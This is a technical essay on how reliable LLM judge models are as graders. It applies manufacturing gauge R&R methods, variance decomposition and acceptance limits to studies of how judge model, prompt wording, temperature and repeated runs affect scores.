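Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of scores within one judge model with the spread between several in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration. GPT-4o Mini scored samples of 200 answers ten times on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of its scores for one answer averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being graded. When GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same answers, the standard deviation among the three models' scores averaged 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as much.

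This is a ratio of standard deviations, although Dalerci and colleagues call it a ratio of variances. The variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17. But the spread between judge models includes some variation between runs. The spread within a judge model was also measured on only one model, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, where runs vary least, so the ratio would probably be smaller at a higher temperature.

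The judge models differed partly in severity. For faithfulness to the source text, Mistral's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's 0.823. But severity was not the main difference, because the models also ranked the answers differently. Their rank correlations averaged between 0.43 and 0.68, almost the same as their agreement on the scores. Dalerci and colleagues found a likely reason when they read the answers with the largest disagreements. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. This affects only answers that rely on inference, so it produces an interaction between judge and answer instead of a uniform shift in scores.

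Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (October 2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, varied both the judge model and the prompt. They collected 1.07 million scores from four judge models under nine prompting strategies, on text in 27 languages. Overall, the judge model accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the strategy for 1.2% and the interaction between the two for 5.6%. The shares differ greatly by task:

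| Task | Judge model | Strategy | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Summarization | 43.8% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Question answering | 25.1% | 5.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 22.2% | 3.6% | 29.7% |

The overall figure of 1.2% understates how much the prompt matters to someone who uses only one judge model. It reflects the strategy's average effect across the four models, in which opposite effects cancel. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the scores Google's Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on average and lowered those Cohere's Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. For a developer with one judge model, both the strategy effect and its interaction with the model matter, and together they account for a third of the variance in mathematics.

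Some of these strategies add worked examples, ask for reasoning, tell the judge model to translate the text first, or combine three runs, so the strategies are not wordings in the sense of Kishore's test. The results therefore show how much scores depend on prompt design, and an analyst can't use the 1.2% as an estimate of wording variation.

The variance shares also depend on which cases were graded. Most were reference answers written by people, and on question answering the average score was above 4.5 out of 5. Since these cases differed little in quality, the judge models could account for a large share of the variance. Translation included one large set of real system outputs, which varied much more. Without that set, the judge model's share for translation rises from 0.6% to 4.8%, and the interaction's from 1.7% to 11.4%. Mehrabi and colleagues also include no term for individual cases,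 so if a judge model favours some cases over others, that variation is counted as unexplained.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, do include the cases. They had 16 models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts and analysed the variation in the squared gap between the ratings and the pupils' later learning gains. Model choice alone accounted for 7% of that variation and prompt choice for 2%, although the estimate for prompts is very uncertain. Interactions accounted for more, with 19% from the combination of model, transcript and rubric item and 14% from the combination of model, prompt and transcript. These are shares of the variation in error, not in scores, so only the pattern is comparable with the other studies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that severity mattered more than interaction on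 a safety benchmark, where the judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance and their interaction with the items for another 16.7%.

### Why studies disagree about wording

Some studies mistake variation between runs for an effect of wording. If an answer passes half the time under each of two wordings, and each wording is run twice, the observed pass rates will differ five times in eight by chance. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem by labelling identical prompts as if they were different wordings. Their measure is 0 when wording has no effect and 0.5 when half the wordings always favour one answer and half always favour the other. With two runs per prompt, the usual calculation gave 0.041 although the true effect was zero. A corrected version, which compares only separate calls with one another, gave −0.005. The correction can also change which judge model looks more sensitive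 to wording. In one comparison, it lowered the figure for a Qwen model from 0.025 to 0.005, but the figure for Gemma 3 only from 0.019 to 0.018.

Lowering the temperature can increase the effect of rewording the prompt. Suppose that at temperature 1 an answer passes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Two runs of the same wording agree 52% of the time, and runs of different wordings agree 48% of the time, so rewording lowers agreement by 4 points. At temperature zero, the first wording always produces a pass and the second always a fail, so rewording lowers agreement by 100 points. The judge model and both prompts are the same, but random variation no longer masks the difference between the wordings.

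Feng and colleagues observed this in a Qwen model. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the variation between calls almost disappeared, while the corrected effect of wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected effect stayed at 0.055 because the two changes offset each other. Simple agreement between wordings rose from 57% to 71%, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that wording mattered less at the lower temperature.

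*JudgeSense* ran 24 of its 25 judge models at temperature zero, so its losses are probably larger than the same models would show at temperature 1. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software that doesn't let the user set the temperature, the loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. But repeats of the same coherence prompt agreed only 68.4% of the time, and Haiku's ratings were less consistent overall despite the smaller measured effect of wording.

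The choice of cases also explains some of the disagreement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, but the two responses to each question were both good and had nearly equal scores. For the similar task in *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only pairs in which a clear majority of people preferred one response, and rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 4.5 points.

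## Splitting the variance among cases, judge models, wordings and runs

A gauge study separates the sources of variation by having every grader score every case several times and comparing the averages. The arithmetic is the same whatever the scores are used for, but which variances count as error depends on that use.

### Telling answers apart or telling systems apart

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. With an LLM grader, this is usually either the answers, as when a developer uses the grader to block dangerous replies, or the systems that wrote them, as when a developer is choosing between two systems.

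Suppose two systems answer an easy question and a hard one. System X scores 5 and 2, and system Y scores 4 and 1. The 3-point gap between the questions is signal for someone screening answers, because the answers to the hard question really are worse, but it is irrelevant to someone comparing systems, because both systems answered the same questions.

Suppose instead that Y scores 1 on the easy question and 4 on the hard one. X still leads by a point on average, but it is 4 points ahead on one question and 2 behind on the other. These differences among the answers are still real, but in a comparison of systems they count as error, because a different set of questions could reverse the result.

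| Source of variation | Telling answers apart | Comparing systems on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Signal | Signal |
| Questions | Signal | Drops out |
| System × question | Signal | Error |
| Judge model × system | Error | Error |
| Judge model × question | Error | Drops out |
| Judge model × system × question | Error | Error |
| Runs | Error | Error |

The table omits the judge models' severity, which matters only when someone compares the scores with a pass mark or with another panel's scores.

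A grader can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. Anand treated systems as the object of measurement and had nine judge models score answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5. Differences between systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on questions from two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on questions from a third, Arena-Hard.

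A claim about one system's average requires yet another way of dividing the variance. If a developer reports how safe a system's replies are across everything users might ask, differences among cases also count as error, because a different sample of questions would give a different figure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyses a safety benchmark this way. It attributes 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average, not in a single score, to judge models. Variation between runs is large for individual items but contributes less than 0.5% of the variance in that average, because averaging over many calls reduces it. These percentages are therefore not comparable with those from a study of single answers.

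### The model with one grader factor

The simplest study has n cases, k graders and r runs of each grader on each case. The model treats every score as a sum:

score = overall mean + case + grader + case-by-grader interaction + run

The case term is the difference between a case's average score and the overall mean, and the grader term is the grader's severity. The interaction is what remains of a grader's long-run average for a case after subtracting the overall mean, the case term and the grader term. The run term is the difference between the score from one call and that long-run average.

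Each of the last four terms has a variance, which the study estimates. The spread of the graders' averages would overstate the grader variance, because even equally severe graders would have slightly different averages due to the interaction and the noise between runs. On average, the variance of the graders' averages equals the grader variance, plus the interaction variance divided by n, plus the run variance divided by n × r.

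Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates this surplus and subtracts it. It uses mean squares (MS in the table). A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary independently. For example, the mean square for graders is n × r times the variance of the graders' averages.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | What the mean square equals on average | Estimated variance |
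|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | n − 1 | runs + r × interaction + k × r × cases | (MS cases − MS interaction) ÷ (k × r) |
| Graders | k − 1 | runs + r × interaction + n × r × graders | (MS graders − MS interaction) ÷ (n × r) |
| Interaction | (n − 1) × (k − 1) | runs + r × interaction | (MS interaction − MS runs) ÷ r |
| Runs | n × k × (r − 1) | runs | MS runs |

The formulas in the last column come from setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving the equations, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the method of moments. They assume that the cases and graders are random samples from larger populations.

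### The manual's ninety readings

The car industry's manual gives readings from a study in which three appraisers each measured ten parts three times, and analyses them in two ways. One of these, the range method, needs only subtraction, averages and a table of constants. For each part and appraiser, the analyst subtracts the lowest of the three readings from the highest. These thirty ranges average 0.3417. Multiplying that average by 0.5908, the constant for three trials, gives a repeatability standard deviation of 0.202.

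The appraisers' averages are 0.190, 0.068 and −0.254, a range of 0.4446. The constant for three appraisers converts this range to a standard deviation of 0.233, and removing the part due to noise between trials leaves 0.230 for reproducibility. The part averages run from −1.571 to 1.940, which gives a standard deviation of 1.105. The square root of the summed squares of repeatability and reproducibility is 0.306, the measurement error. Combining this with the part variation in the same way gives a total of 1.146, so the %GRR, which is measurement error as a share of the total, is 26.68%.

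The manual also reports the number of distinct categories (ndc), which is roughly how many groups the instrument can reliably sort the parts into. It is 1.41 times the standard deviation of the parts divided by the standard deviation of the measurement error. Here it is 5.09, which the manual rounds down to 5.

ANOVA starts from the same readings:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Mean square |
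|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 9 | 88.3619 | 9.8180 |
| Appraisers | 2 | 3.1673 | 1.5836 |
| Interaction | 18 | 0.3590 | 0.0199 |
| Trials | 60 | 2.7589 | 0.0460 |

The formula gives an interaction variance of (0.0199 − 0.0460) ÷ 3, or about −0.009. A variance can't be negative, so the manual drops the interaction from the model and pools its sum of squares with that of the trials. The pooled mean square is (0.3590 + 2.7589) ÷ (18 + 60) = 0.0400, which becomes the repeatability variance and replaces the interaction mean square in the other formulas. The variance is then (1.5836 − 0.0400) ÷ 30 = 0.0515 for appraisers and (9.8180 − 0.0400) ÷ 9 = 1.0864 for parts.

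| | Range method | ANOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, standard deviation | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| Reproducibility, standard deviation | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| All measurement error, standard deviation | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Parts, standard deviation | 1.105 | 1.042 |
| %GRR | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| ndc before cutting down | 5.09 | 4.86 |
| ndc | 5 | 4 |

The two methods give almost the same measurement error. They differ more on the variation among parts, because the range method uses only the highest and lowest part averages while ANOVA uses all ten. This small difference becomes a whole category when the number of categories is rounded down, and the manual's minimum is five. ANOVA is the better choice for graders because the range method can't estimate an interaction.

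The manual's percentages are ratios of standard deviations, so they don't add up to 100%. In the ANOVA results, measurement error is 27.9% of the total standard deviation but only 7.8% of the total variance. Papers on LLM graders usually report shares of variance, which look smaller. The reader has to take the square root of such a share to compare it with a %GRR, so a variance share of 9% corresponds to a %GRR of 30%.

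### Negative estimates

Each estimate except the one for runs is a difference between two mean squares, and both vary by chance. When the true variance is close to zero, the difference will often be negative. *CyclicJudge* had this problem when it estimated how much quality varied among a system's repeated answers to the same prompt. For the Gemini and Claude systems on MT-Bench, it set negative estimates to zero and concluded that this variation was negligible compared with the residual noise. The residual variances were 0.66 and 0.83, however, so the zero estimates do not rule out a modest amount of real variation.

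How an analyst treats a negative estimate affects the other figures. If the analyst sets the interaction in the manual's data to zero but doesn't pool it with the trials, the %GRR rises from 27.9% to 28.8%. Setting negative values to zero also makes the estimates slightly too high on average, because it removes errors in only one direction. When deciding whether to keep a term in the model, Stanford AIMS Lab advises asking whether it changes the conclusion, such as the reliability or the ranking, as well as whether it is statistically significant.

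A strongly negative estimate is also a reason to look at the raw scores. In the manual's data, the mean square for the interaction is only 0.43 times that for the trials. With no interaction and equal noise for all appraisers, a ratio this low would occur only about 3% of the time. But the noise differed widely between appraisers, with an average range over three trials of 0.18 for appraiser A and 0.51 for appraiser B. On one part, B recorded 0.01, 1.03 and 0.20. That range of 1.02 exceeds the manual's limit of 0.88, above which readings should be repeated or discarded, but the worked example keeps them. A single repeatability figure for three judge models can hide the same problem, because it is an average and may not be accurate for any of them.

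### Adding the wording as a separate factor

Splitting the grader into a wording and a judge model adds four terms to the statistical model. Kishore fits this larger model to the 7,200 simulated scores described earlier. The 120 texts stand for English learners' requests to a professor for more time, and the scale runs from 0 to 5.

| Term | Meaning | Variance | Share | 95% interval for the variance |
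|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Some requests score higher with all graders | 1.089 | 67.5% | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Wording | Some wordings are stricter | 0.053 | 3.3% | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Judge model | Some models are stricter | 0.077 | 4.8% | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Case × wording | A wording moves some cases more than others | 0.052 | 3.2% | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Case × judge model | A model favours some cases over others | 0.154 | 9.5% | 0.126 to 0.191 |
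| Wording × judge model | A wording is strict with one model and lenient with another | 0.009 | 0.5% | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Case × wording × judge model | One pairing of wording and model favours certain cases | 0.072 | 4.5% | 0.064 to 0.083 |
| Run | Repeated calls differ | 0.108 | 6.7% | 0.104 to 0.112 |

In gauge-study terms, the last row is repeatability, and the six rows above it make up reproducibility, which accounts for 25.8% of the variance. Together they give a %GRR of 57% and an ndc of 2. The largest source of error is disagreement among judge models about particular requests. Differences in the models' overall severity contribute less, even though their average scores ranged from 2.41 to 2.97.

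Interaction variance can be above zero even when judge models put cases in the same order. If one model scores three answers 1, 3 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the order and the average are the same, but the second model's scores are closer to the middle. Ba and colleagues separate this effect in their model of judges' preferences by giving each judge model a multiplier for how strongly it responds to differences in quality. Without such a multiplier, an analyst can look for the effect by plotting one model's average scores against another's. Points close to a line with a slope other than 1 show that the models use the scale differently, while a wide scatter shows that they disagree about the cases.

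### How runs can agree at .93 when reliability is .74

The variances in Kishore's table explain why the median agreement between runs is .93 while the reliability of a single score is .74. When the wording and judge model stay fixed, their interactions with the case are the same in every run, so comparing runs counts those interactions as real differences among the cases. Adding the three interaction variances to the case variance gives 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 = 1.367. With a run variance of 0.108, the expected agreement between runs is 1.367 / (1.367 + 0.108) = .93.

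If both the wording and the judge model changed, only the variance among cases (1.089) would carry over, so reliability would be 1.089 ÷ 1.475 = .74. This figure applies to rankings. If someone compares the scores with a pass mark, the three severity terms also count as error, which raises the denominator to 1.614 and lowers reliability to .67.

### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other. In Kishore's design, judge model, request and wording are crossed because every judge model scores every request under every wording. Runs are nested within each combination of the three because the second run of one combination doesn't correspond to the second run of another.

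A crossed design, in which every judge model scores the same answers, makes it possible to separate differences between judges from differences between answers. Suppose judge model A scores one set of fifty answers and averages 4.0, while judge model B scores a different set and averages 3.5. B may be stricter, or its answers may be worse, and it is impossible to determine which from these scores. Factories sometimes have to use such designs because testing destroys the part, but studies of LLM graders rarely face that constraint.

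Runs can also become a crossed factor by accident. If an engineer makes all the first runs on Monday and all the second runs on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight affects all the second runs. Day is then a separate factor, and the statistical model needs a term for it.

Some studies need another level of nesting because both the system's answers and the grader's scores vary. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three independent sets of answers from each system and graded each set three times with a panel of three judge models, so gradings were nested within sets of answers. The standard deviation between sets of answers was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between repeated gradings of the same set. A study that generated a new answer before every grading would have mixed the two and attributed the system's variation to the grader.

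### What a single run cannot show

Many studies call each grader only once per case, so researchers cannot tell whether an unusual score would recur or happened by chance. Anand writes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". With one run, the three-way interaction and the run term in Kishore's model would merge into a single term with 11.2% of the variance. In the simpler model with one grader factor, the entire interaction between cases and graders would merge with the noise.

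The total error remains correct, so a single-run version of Kishore's study would still give a reliability of about .74. But the analyst would not know how much of the merged 11.2% would disappear with repeated calls. Two runs per combination are enough to separate the terms. If that costs too much, the study can repeat only a random subset of the combinations.

### Why three judge models give such wide intervals

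The interval for the variance in judge-model severity in Kishore's table runs from 0.020 to 4.136, a factor of about 200. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.14 and 2.0 points, on a scale that spans only 5 points. The study has 7,200 scores, but only the three judge models' averages show how much severity varies between models. More cases and runs would make those averages more precise but would not show how strict a fourth model would be.

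The interval is wide because the spread is estimated from so few values. If severity is normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate with three values, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten.

Factory studies have the same weakness. In the manual's ANOVA results, the standard deviation for appraisers is 0.227, with a 90% interval from 0.129 to 1.001. The interval for all measurement error runs from 0.237 to 1.033. If the parts' standard deviation is exactly 1.042, those limits put %GRR between 22% and 70%. For the range method, the manual prints an upper limit of 0.363 for all measurement error and 1.016 for the appraisers alone. The first limit must be too low, because all measurement error includes the variation from appraisers.

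The interval for the case-by-model interaction is much narrower, because 120 requests and three models provide many examples of disagreement. It depends on the assumption that other judge models would disagree about cases as much as these three do, and an unusual model could disagree far more.

Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Suitable judge models are scarcer, so Kishore suggests reporting the interval, treating the models as fixed and limiting the claim to them, or using Bayesian estimation, which combines the scores with prior assumptions about plausible variances. Hardy and Kim use Bayesian estimation and compute their reliability coefficients from the whole range of variances that fit the data, so each coefficient has its own interval. With three judge models, such an interval will depend heavily on the prior assumptions, so a report should state them.

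### Running a study

The cases should be a random sample of what the grader will score in use, because the measured reliability depends on how much they vary. If Kishore's requests had been half as varied, with the same errors, the reliability of a single score would have been .41 instead of .74. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* criticises an earlier study for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge, because that figure also depends on the answers being scored. Choosing cases is difficult with safety data. In the benchmark that *Hidden Measurement Error* analyses, 94% of verdicts were "safe", and the disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline cases. A study can include extra borderline cases to learn more about them, but should report them separately from the random sample.

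The judge models should be models the developer would consider using. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model reached through another provider. Anand included these three to test how the choice of panel affected the results. They increased the disagreement, so Anand bases the main conclusions on the other six. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends running a small crossed pilot before a large study, varying the settings likely to change in use. A pilot with 60 cases, six wordings, three judge models and two runs takes 2,160 calls. Its variances show which factor needs more levels in the main design.

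A program should shuffle all the calls together, so that a change to the servers partway through doesn't look like an effect of wording. A good alternative is to finish one shuffled round of all the combinations before starting the next, as the manual does with parts. This makes any drift between rounds visible and lets the study stop after any complete round.

For each call, Anand logs the model version, the time, the response identifier and a hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text). Kishore adds that researchers should keep the raw outputs. With these, an analyst who finds a fault in the parser can extract the scores again without repeating the calls.

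Some replies will contain no usable score, because the judge model refused, broke the format or ran out of tokens. Anand's reasoning models returned empty replies when the token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. In a later part of the study, which used longer prompts, one judge model failed so often that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. Recording a missing score as zero is a mistake. In a multiple-choice test described in *Hidden Measurement Error*, one prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

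It is better to set a rule for retries in advance, leave the remaining failures blank and report their rate for each judge model and wording. Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated scores at random and no variance changed by more than 0.001, but real failures are rarely random. If a judge model refuses to grade the most dangerous answers, the remaining scores will make the answers look more alike than they are, and no statistical method can fully correct this bias.

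The ANOVA formulas need the same number of runs in every combination. A linear mixed model doesn't, so it is the usual choice once some scores are missing. Kishore uses the lme4 package for the statistics language R. With this section's names for the factors, the model is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|case) + (1|wording) + (1|judge)
          + (1|case:wording) + (1|case:judge) + (1|wording:judge)
          + (1|case:wording:judge)
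```

The 1 at the start stands for the overall mean. The package estimates one variance for each term in brackets, and the remaining variance is the run variance. It uses restricted maximum likelihood, which chooses the variances that make the observed scores most probable after allowing for the estimated mean. On Kishore's complete data, the results matched the ANOVA formulas to three decimal places. Instead of a negative variance, the package returns zero and warns of a "singular" fit. To treat the judge models as fixed, the analyst replaces `(1|judge)` with `judge`, which estimates each model's average instead of a variance.

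The mixed model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also assumes the same amount of noise everywhere on the scale, which is wrong when many scores are near the top and can't go much higher. Kishore recommends then checking the results against an ordinal model, which treats the scores as ordered categories. Pass-or-fail grades need a separate model.

To check whether the analysis underestimates noise, Anand collected two more sets of answers from twelve of the systems, with identical settings, and entered each set as if it came from a new system. The true difference between these copies is zero, so if the analysis finds clear differences between them more often than its stated error rate allows, it has underestimated the noise.

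## Acceptance limits in manufacturing and what they mean for a grader

A gauge study measures how much error an instrument adds, and someone must then decide whether that error is acceptable. Factories usually follow guidelines from the car industry's manual. Kishore's simulated grader falls far short of these guidelines, although it does much better by other published standards.

### The manual's guidelines

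| %GRR | Guideline | Comments by Down and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Generally acceptable | Especially useful for sorting parts or for tight control of a process |
| 10% to 30% | May be acceptable for some applications | Depends on the importance of the measurement and the cost of the gauge, rework or repair; the customer should approve |
| Over 30% | Unacceptable | Make every effort to improve; averaging several readings may help |

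The number of distinct categories (ndc) should also be at least five.

Down and colleagues warn against accepting or rejecting an instrument on the %GRR limits alone. A %GRR is an estimate, so a gauge at 29% may be no better than one at 31%. Suppliers facing a firm limit may also be tempted to lower the figure without improving the gauge, either by leaving real sources of variation out of the study or by measuring parts that differ more than production parts do. Someone testing an LLM grader could lower the figure in the same ways, by using one judge model and one prompt wording at temperature zero, or by choosing only excellent and terrible answers.

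How much error is tolerable also depends on the use. Down and colleagues note that a room thermostat may have a %GRR of up to 30% and still keep people comfortable, while a laboratory needs finer control. They want the customer to approve any instrument in the middle band. For a grader, the customer is whoever relies on the scores, such as a regulator or a company deploying the system, and not just the team that built the grader.

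### Variation, variance and tolerance

The 10% and 30% limits apply to standard deviations. *Is my measurement system acceptable?*, a help page for the statistics program Minitab, also gives them as shares of variance, 1% and 9%. Most papers on LLM graders report shares of variance, so the 1% and 9% limits apply to their figures.

Analysts can also compare the error with the tolerance, the distance between the smallest and largest permitted values. They divide six times the standard deviation of the error by the tolerance. Down and colleagues recommend comparing the error with the tolerance when a factory uses the gauge to accept or reject parts, and with process variation when it uses the gauge to keep a process steady.

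Gauge error as a percentage of the tolerance can be very different from gauge error as a percentage of total variation. Suppose a rod may be up to 0.3 mm longer or shorter than its target, a tolerance of 0.6 mm. The true lengths have a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, and the gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. The error is then 10% of the tolerance but 45% of the total variation. This gauge is good at finding rods that won't fit, because almost no rod comes near the limits, but it is too crude for monitoring the process by the manual's guidelines.

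A grader's scores have no obvious tolerance. A pass mark sets a lower limit, but the top of the scale is only the highest possible score, not an upper limit on what is acceptable. The errors of Kishore's simulated grader have a standard deviation of 0.72 points. Even if the tolerance covered the entire 5-point scale, the precision-to-tolerance ratio would be 87%.

### Wheeler's objections

The statistician Donald Wheeler has criticised the manual's method for decades. In *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*, Wheeler (2011) approves of how the study collects data but not of how it analyses them. In a reply to a reader, he recalls presenting most of these points in 1992 to the manual's publishers, who then gave him an award and "changed very little in the procedure". Wheeler (2021) repeats the criticism in *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study*.

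One objection is that percentages of the total standard deviation do not add up to 100. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018), which explains Wheeler's approach, uses a study where three operators each measured the thickness of five parts twice. Repeatability was 28%, reproducibility 15% and part variation 95%, which makes 138%. As shares of variance, the figures are 8%, 2% and 90%. Ermer (2006), in *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, makes the same objection using data where the total is 131%. Ermer warns that the inflated percentages may lead a company to work on a gauge that is already good enough when it should be making its product more consistent.

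The complaint is fair about how the results look, but it doesn't show that the limits are too strict. An instrument whose error exceeds 30% of the total standard deviation also exceeds 9% of the total variance, so converting both the results and the limits to variance leaves every verdict unchanged.

Wheeler's stronger objection is that the limits reject useful instruments. In the thickness study, the %GRR is 32%, which makes the gauge unacceptable under these limits, yet about 90% of the variance in its readings comes from real differences between parts. SPC for Excel could find no justification for choosing 10% and 30%. The result also depends on the method of calculation: the range method gives 32%, while ANOVA gives 29% for the same thirty readings, which may be acceptable.

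### Wheeler's four classes

Wheeler grades an instrument by its intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in its readings that comes from real differences between parts. The classes describe how well the instrument works with a control chart, a plot of readings over time with limits three standard deviations above and below the average. A point outside the limits is a warning that the process has changed. Minitab lists the classes as follows:

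| Class | Intraclass correlation | Loss of signal | Chance of a warning within ten points | Chance with additional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 to 1.00 | Less than 11% | 99% to 100% | 100% |
| Second | 0.50 to 0.80 | 11% to 29% | 88% to 99% | 100% |
| Third | 0.20 to 0.50 | 29% to 55% | 40% to 88% | 92% to 100% |
| Fourth | 0 to 0.20 | More than 55% | 3% to 40% | 8% to 92% |

The chances apply to a shift of three standard deviations in the process average. The additional tests look for patterns, such as several points in a row on the same side of the average.

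These boundaries have calculable consequences, unlike the manual's limits. Measurement error widens the spread of the readings, so a true shift of 3 standard deviations appears as 3 times the square root of the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.80, the shift appears as 2.68 standard deviations, which is 11% smaller. Each new point then has a 38% chance of falling outside the control limits, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is 99%. At 0.50, the shift appears as 2.12 standard deviations, and the chances are 19% for each point and 88% for at least one of ten.

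A developer who tracks a system's average score from week to week is doing something similar. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1 point and each weekly average covers 100 of them, three standard deviations of those averages is 0.3 points. A first-class grader would almost certainly reveal a drop of that size within ten weeks. But its class is little evidence of whether it would catch one dangerous answer among thousands, since a single answer barely moves the average.

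### Why some users need stricter limits

Minitab attributes the disagreement to different uses. The manual's limits come from an industry that needs precise measurements to meet tight tolerances, while Wheeler's classes come from efforts to improve processes by detecting shifts in their averages. A reader replying to Wheeler as GaryAC complained that his approach offers no way to judge a gauge when there is a specification to meet.

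The gauge described above has an intraclass correlation of 0.80. If the rods varied five times as much and the gauge's errors were five times as large, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05 mm, the correlation would still be 0.80 and the %GRR still 45%, so the gauge would stay in the same class. But some rods would now come close to the limits. The gauge would reject 16% of rods that are 0.05 mm inside a limit and accept 16% of those that are 0.05 mm outside it. With the original error of 0.01 mm, both mistakes would be extremely rare.

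The percentage of tolerance distinguishes these two situations, rising from 10% to 50%, but the intraclass correlation and the share of total variation cannot. In a reply to Wheeler, William Levinson considers the standard deviation of the gauge's errors more useful than the ratios because it gives the chances of passing bad parts and scrapping good ones. The same reasoning applies to a grader that decides which answers reach users.

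### Converting a reliability coefficient

Studies of LLM graders often report a reliability coefficient, R, instead of a %GRR. Since R is the true variance divided by the total variance, the error's share of the variance is 1 − R. %GRR compares standard deviations, so it is the square root of that share:

%GRR = 100 × √(1 − R)

The true variance divided by the error variance is R ÷ (1 − R). Its square root is the ratio of standard deviations that appears in the number of distinct categories:

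ndc = 1.41 × √(R ÷ (1 − R)), rounded down

| R | %GRR | ndc | Manual's guideline for %GRR | Wheeler's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 26% | 5 | May be acceptable | First |
| 0.90 | 32% | 4 | Unacceptable | First |
| 0.80 | 45% | 2 | Unacceptable | First, at the boundary |
| 0.675 (simulated grader) | 57% | 2 | Unacceptable | Second |

An instrument with an R of 0.90 is therefore in Wheeler's best class but the manual's worst. SAS software offers Wheeler's analysis as an "Honest Gauge R&R Study". In a SAS example with an intraclass correlation of 0.933, the software labels the instrument "First Class", but the instrument's %GRR is 26%, which the manual's guidelines allow only for some applications.

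A %GRR under 10% requires an R above 0.99. The 30% limit corresponds to an R of 0.91, but five distinct categories require an R of about 0.926, or a %GRR of 27%. An instrument with a %GRR between 27% and 30% therefore meets the manual's 30% limit but not its guideline of at least five categories. The ANOVA of the manual's own ninety readings gives such a result, with a %GRR of 27.9% and four distinct categories.

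The conversion is correct only if R includes all the errors that belong in %GRR. For the simulated grader, the agreement between runs (.93) would convert to a %GRR of 26% and five categories, and the reliability for rankings (.74) to a %GRR of 51%. However, only the coefficient of .675 includes all the errors that a gauge study counts.

Averaging brings the simulated grader closer to the limits. With four wordings, three judge models and one run of each combination, Kishore calculates a coefficient of .90, which makes the %GRR 32% and the ndc 4, so twelve calls per case still don't meet the manual's guidelines. But the average of those calls correlates at .88 with the average of three simulated human raters, well above the benchmark of .70 that Kishore takes from research on automated scoring. The simulated human raters would also fail the manual's guidelines, with a %GRR of 62% for one rater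 and 41% for the average of three. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the gap between the manufacturing guidelines and the scoring benchmark but don't measure how good real raters are.

### Short scales

The ndc can make a grader with a short scale look better than it is. The ndc is roughly the number of bands that fit into a range six standard deviations of the true scores wide, where each band is 4.3 standard deviations of the error wide. For the simulated grader, that range is 6.3 points, but the scale is only 5 points long. Each band is 3.1 points wide, so two fit into the range but only one fits on the scale.

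Down and colleagues also advise using an instrument that can show changes as small as a tenth of the process variation. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5 has only four steps, so a single score is usually too coarse. Allowing fractions solves this only if the judge model uses them meaningfully. Averaging several scores also gives finer readings if the scores vary.

### Adding easy cases

A developer can lower a grader's %GRR by changing the cases. Suppose eight ordinary answers deserve scores of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the errors stay that size, adding two terrible answers that deserve a 1 and two excellent ones that deserve a 9 lowers the %GRR, because the deserved scores then vary more.

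| | Eight ordinary answers | With four extreme answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the true scores | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| %GRR | 47% | 26% |
| ndc | 2 | 5 |
| Wheeler's class | Second | First |

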